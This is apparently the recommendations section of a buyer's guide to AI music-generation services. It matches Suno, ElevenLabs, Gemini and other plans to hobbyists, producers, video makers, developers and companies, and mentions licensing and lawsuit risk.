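A hobbyist can start with the free plans. Suno allows more songs a day and its singing is rated higher, while ElevenMusic lets people keep more of what they make. The Gemini app is the quickest for a one-off greeting. Someone who wants their own voice on the songs has a good reason to pay for Suno Pro.

Suno Premier is the strongest choice for songwriters and producers who plan to release music and will use Studio. Pro costs a third as much and suits those who release only a song or two a month. Both plans carry some risk, because the lawsuits against Suno could still force changes to its models.

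ElevenCreative is convenient for a video maker who needs a voiceover and a few short pieces of music timed to the video. Suno Pro is cheaper for someone who tries dozens of ideas before choosing one.

Developers have the clearest reason to choose Music v2, because their software can set the length of each section and replace one passage while keeping the rest, all for a predictable price. If they only need a large supply of simple tracks, Sonauto or an open model costs much less.

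A large company with cautious lawyers may prefer ElevenLabs because ElevenLabs says it has trained only on licensed music. The buyer should get both that claim and an indemnity written into its contract.
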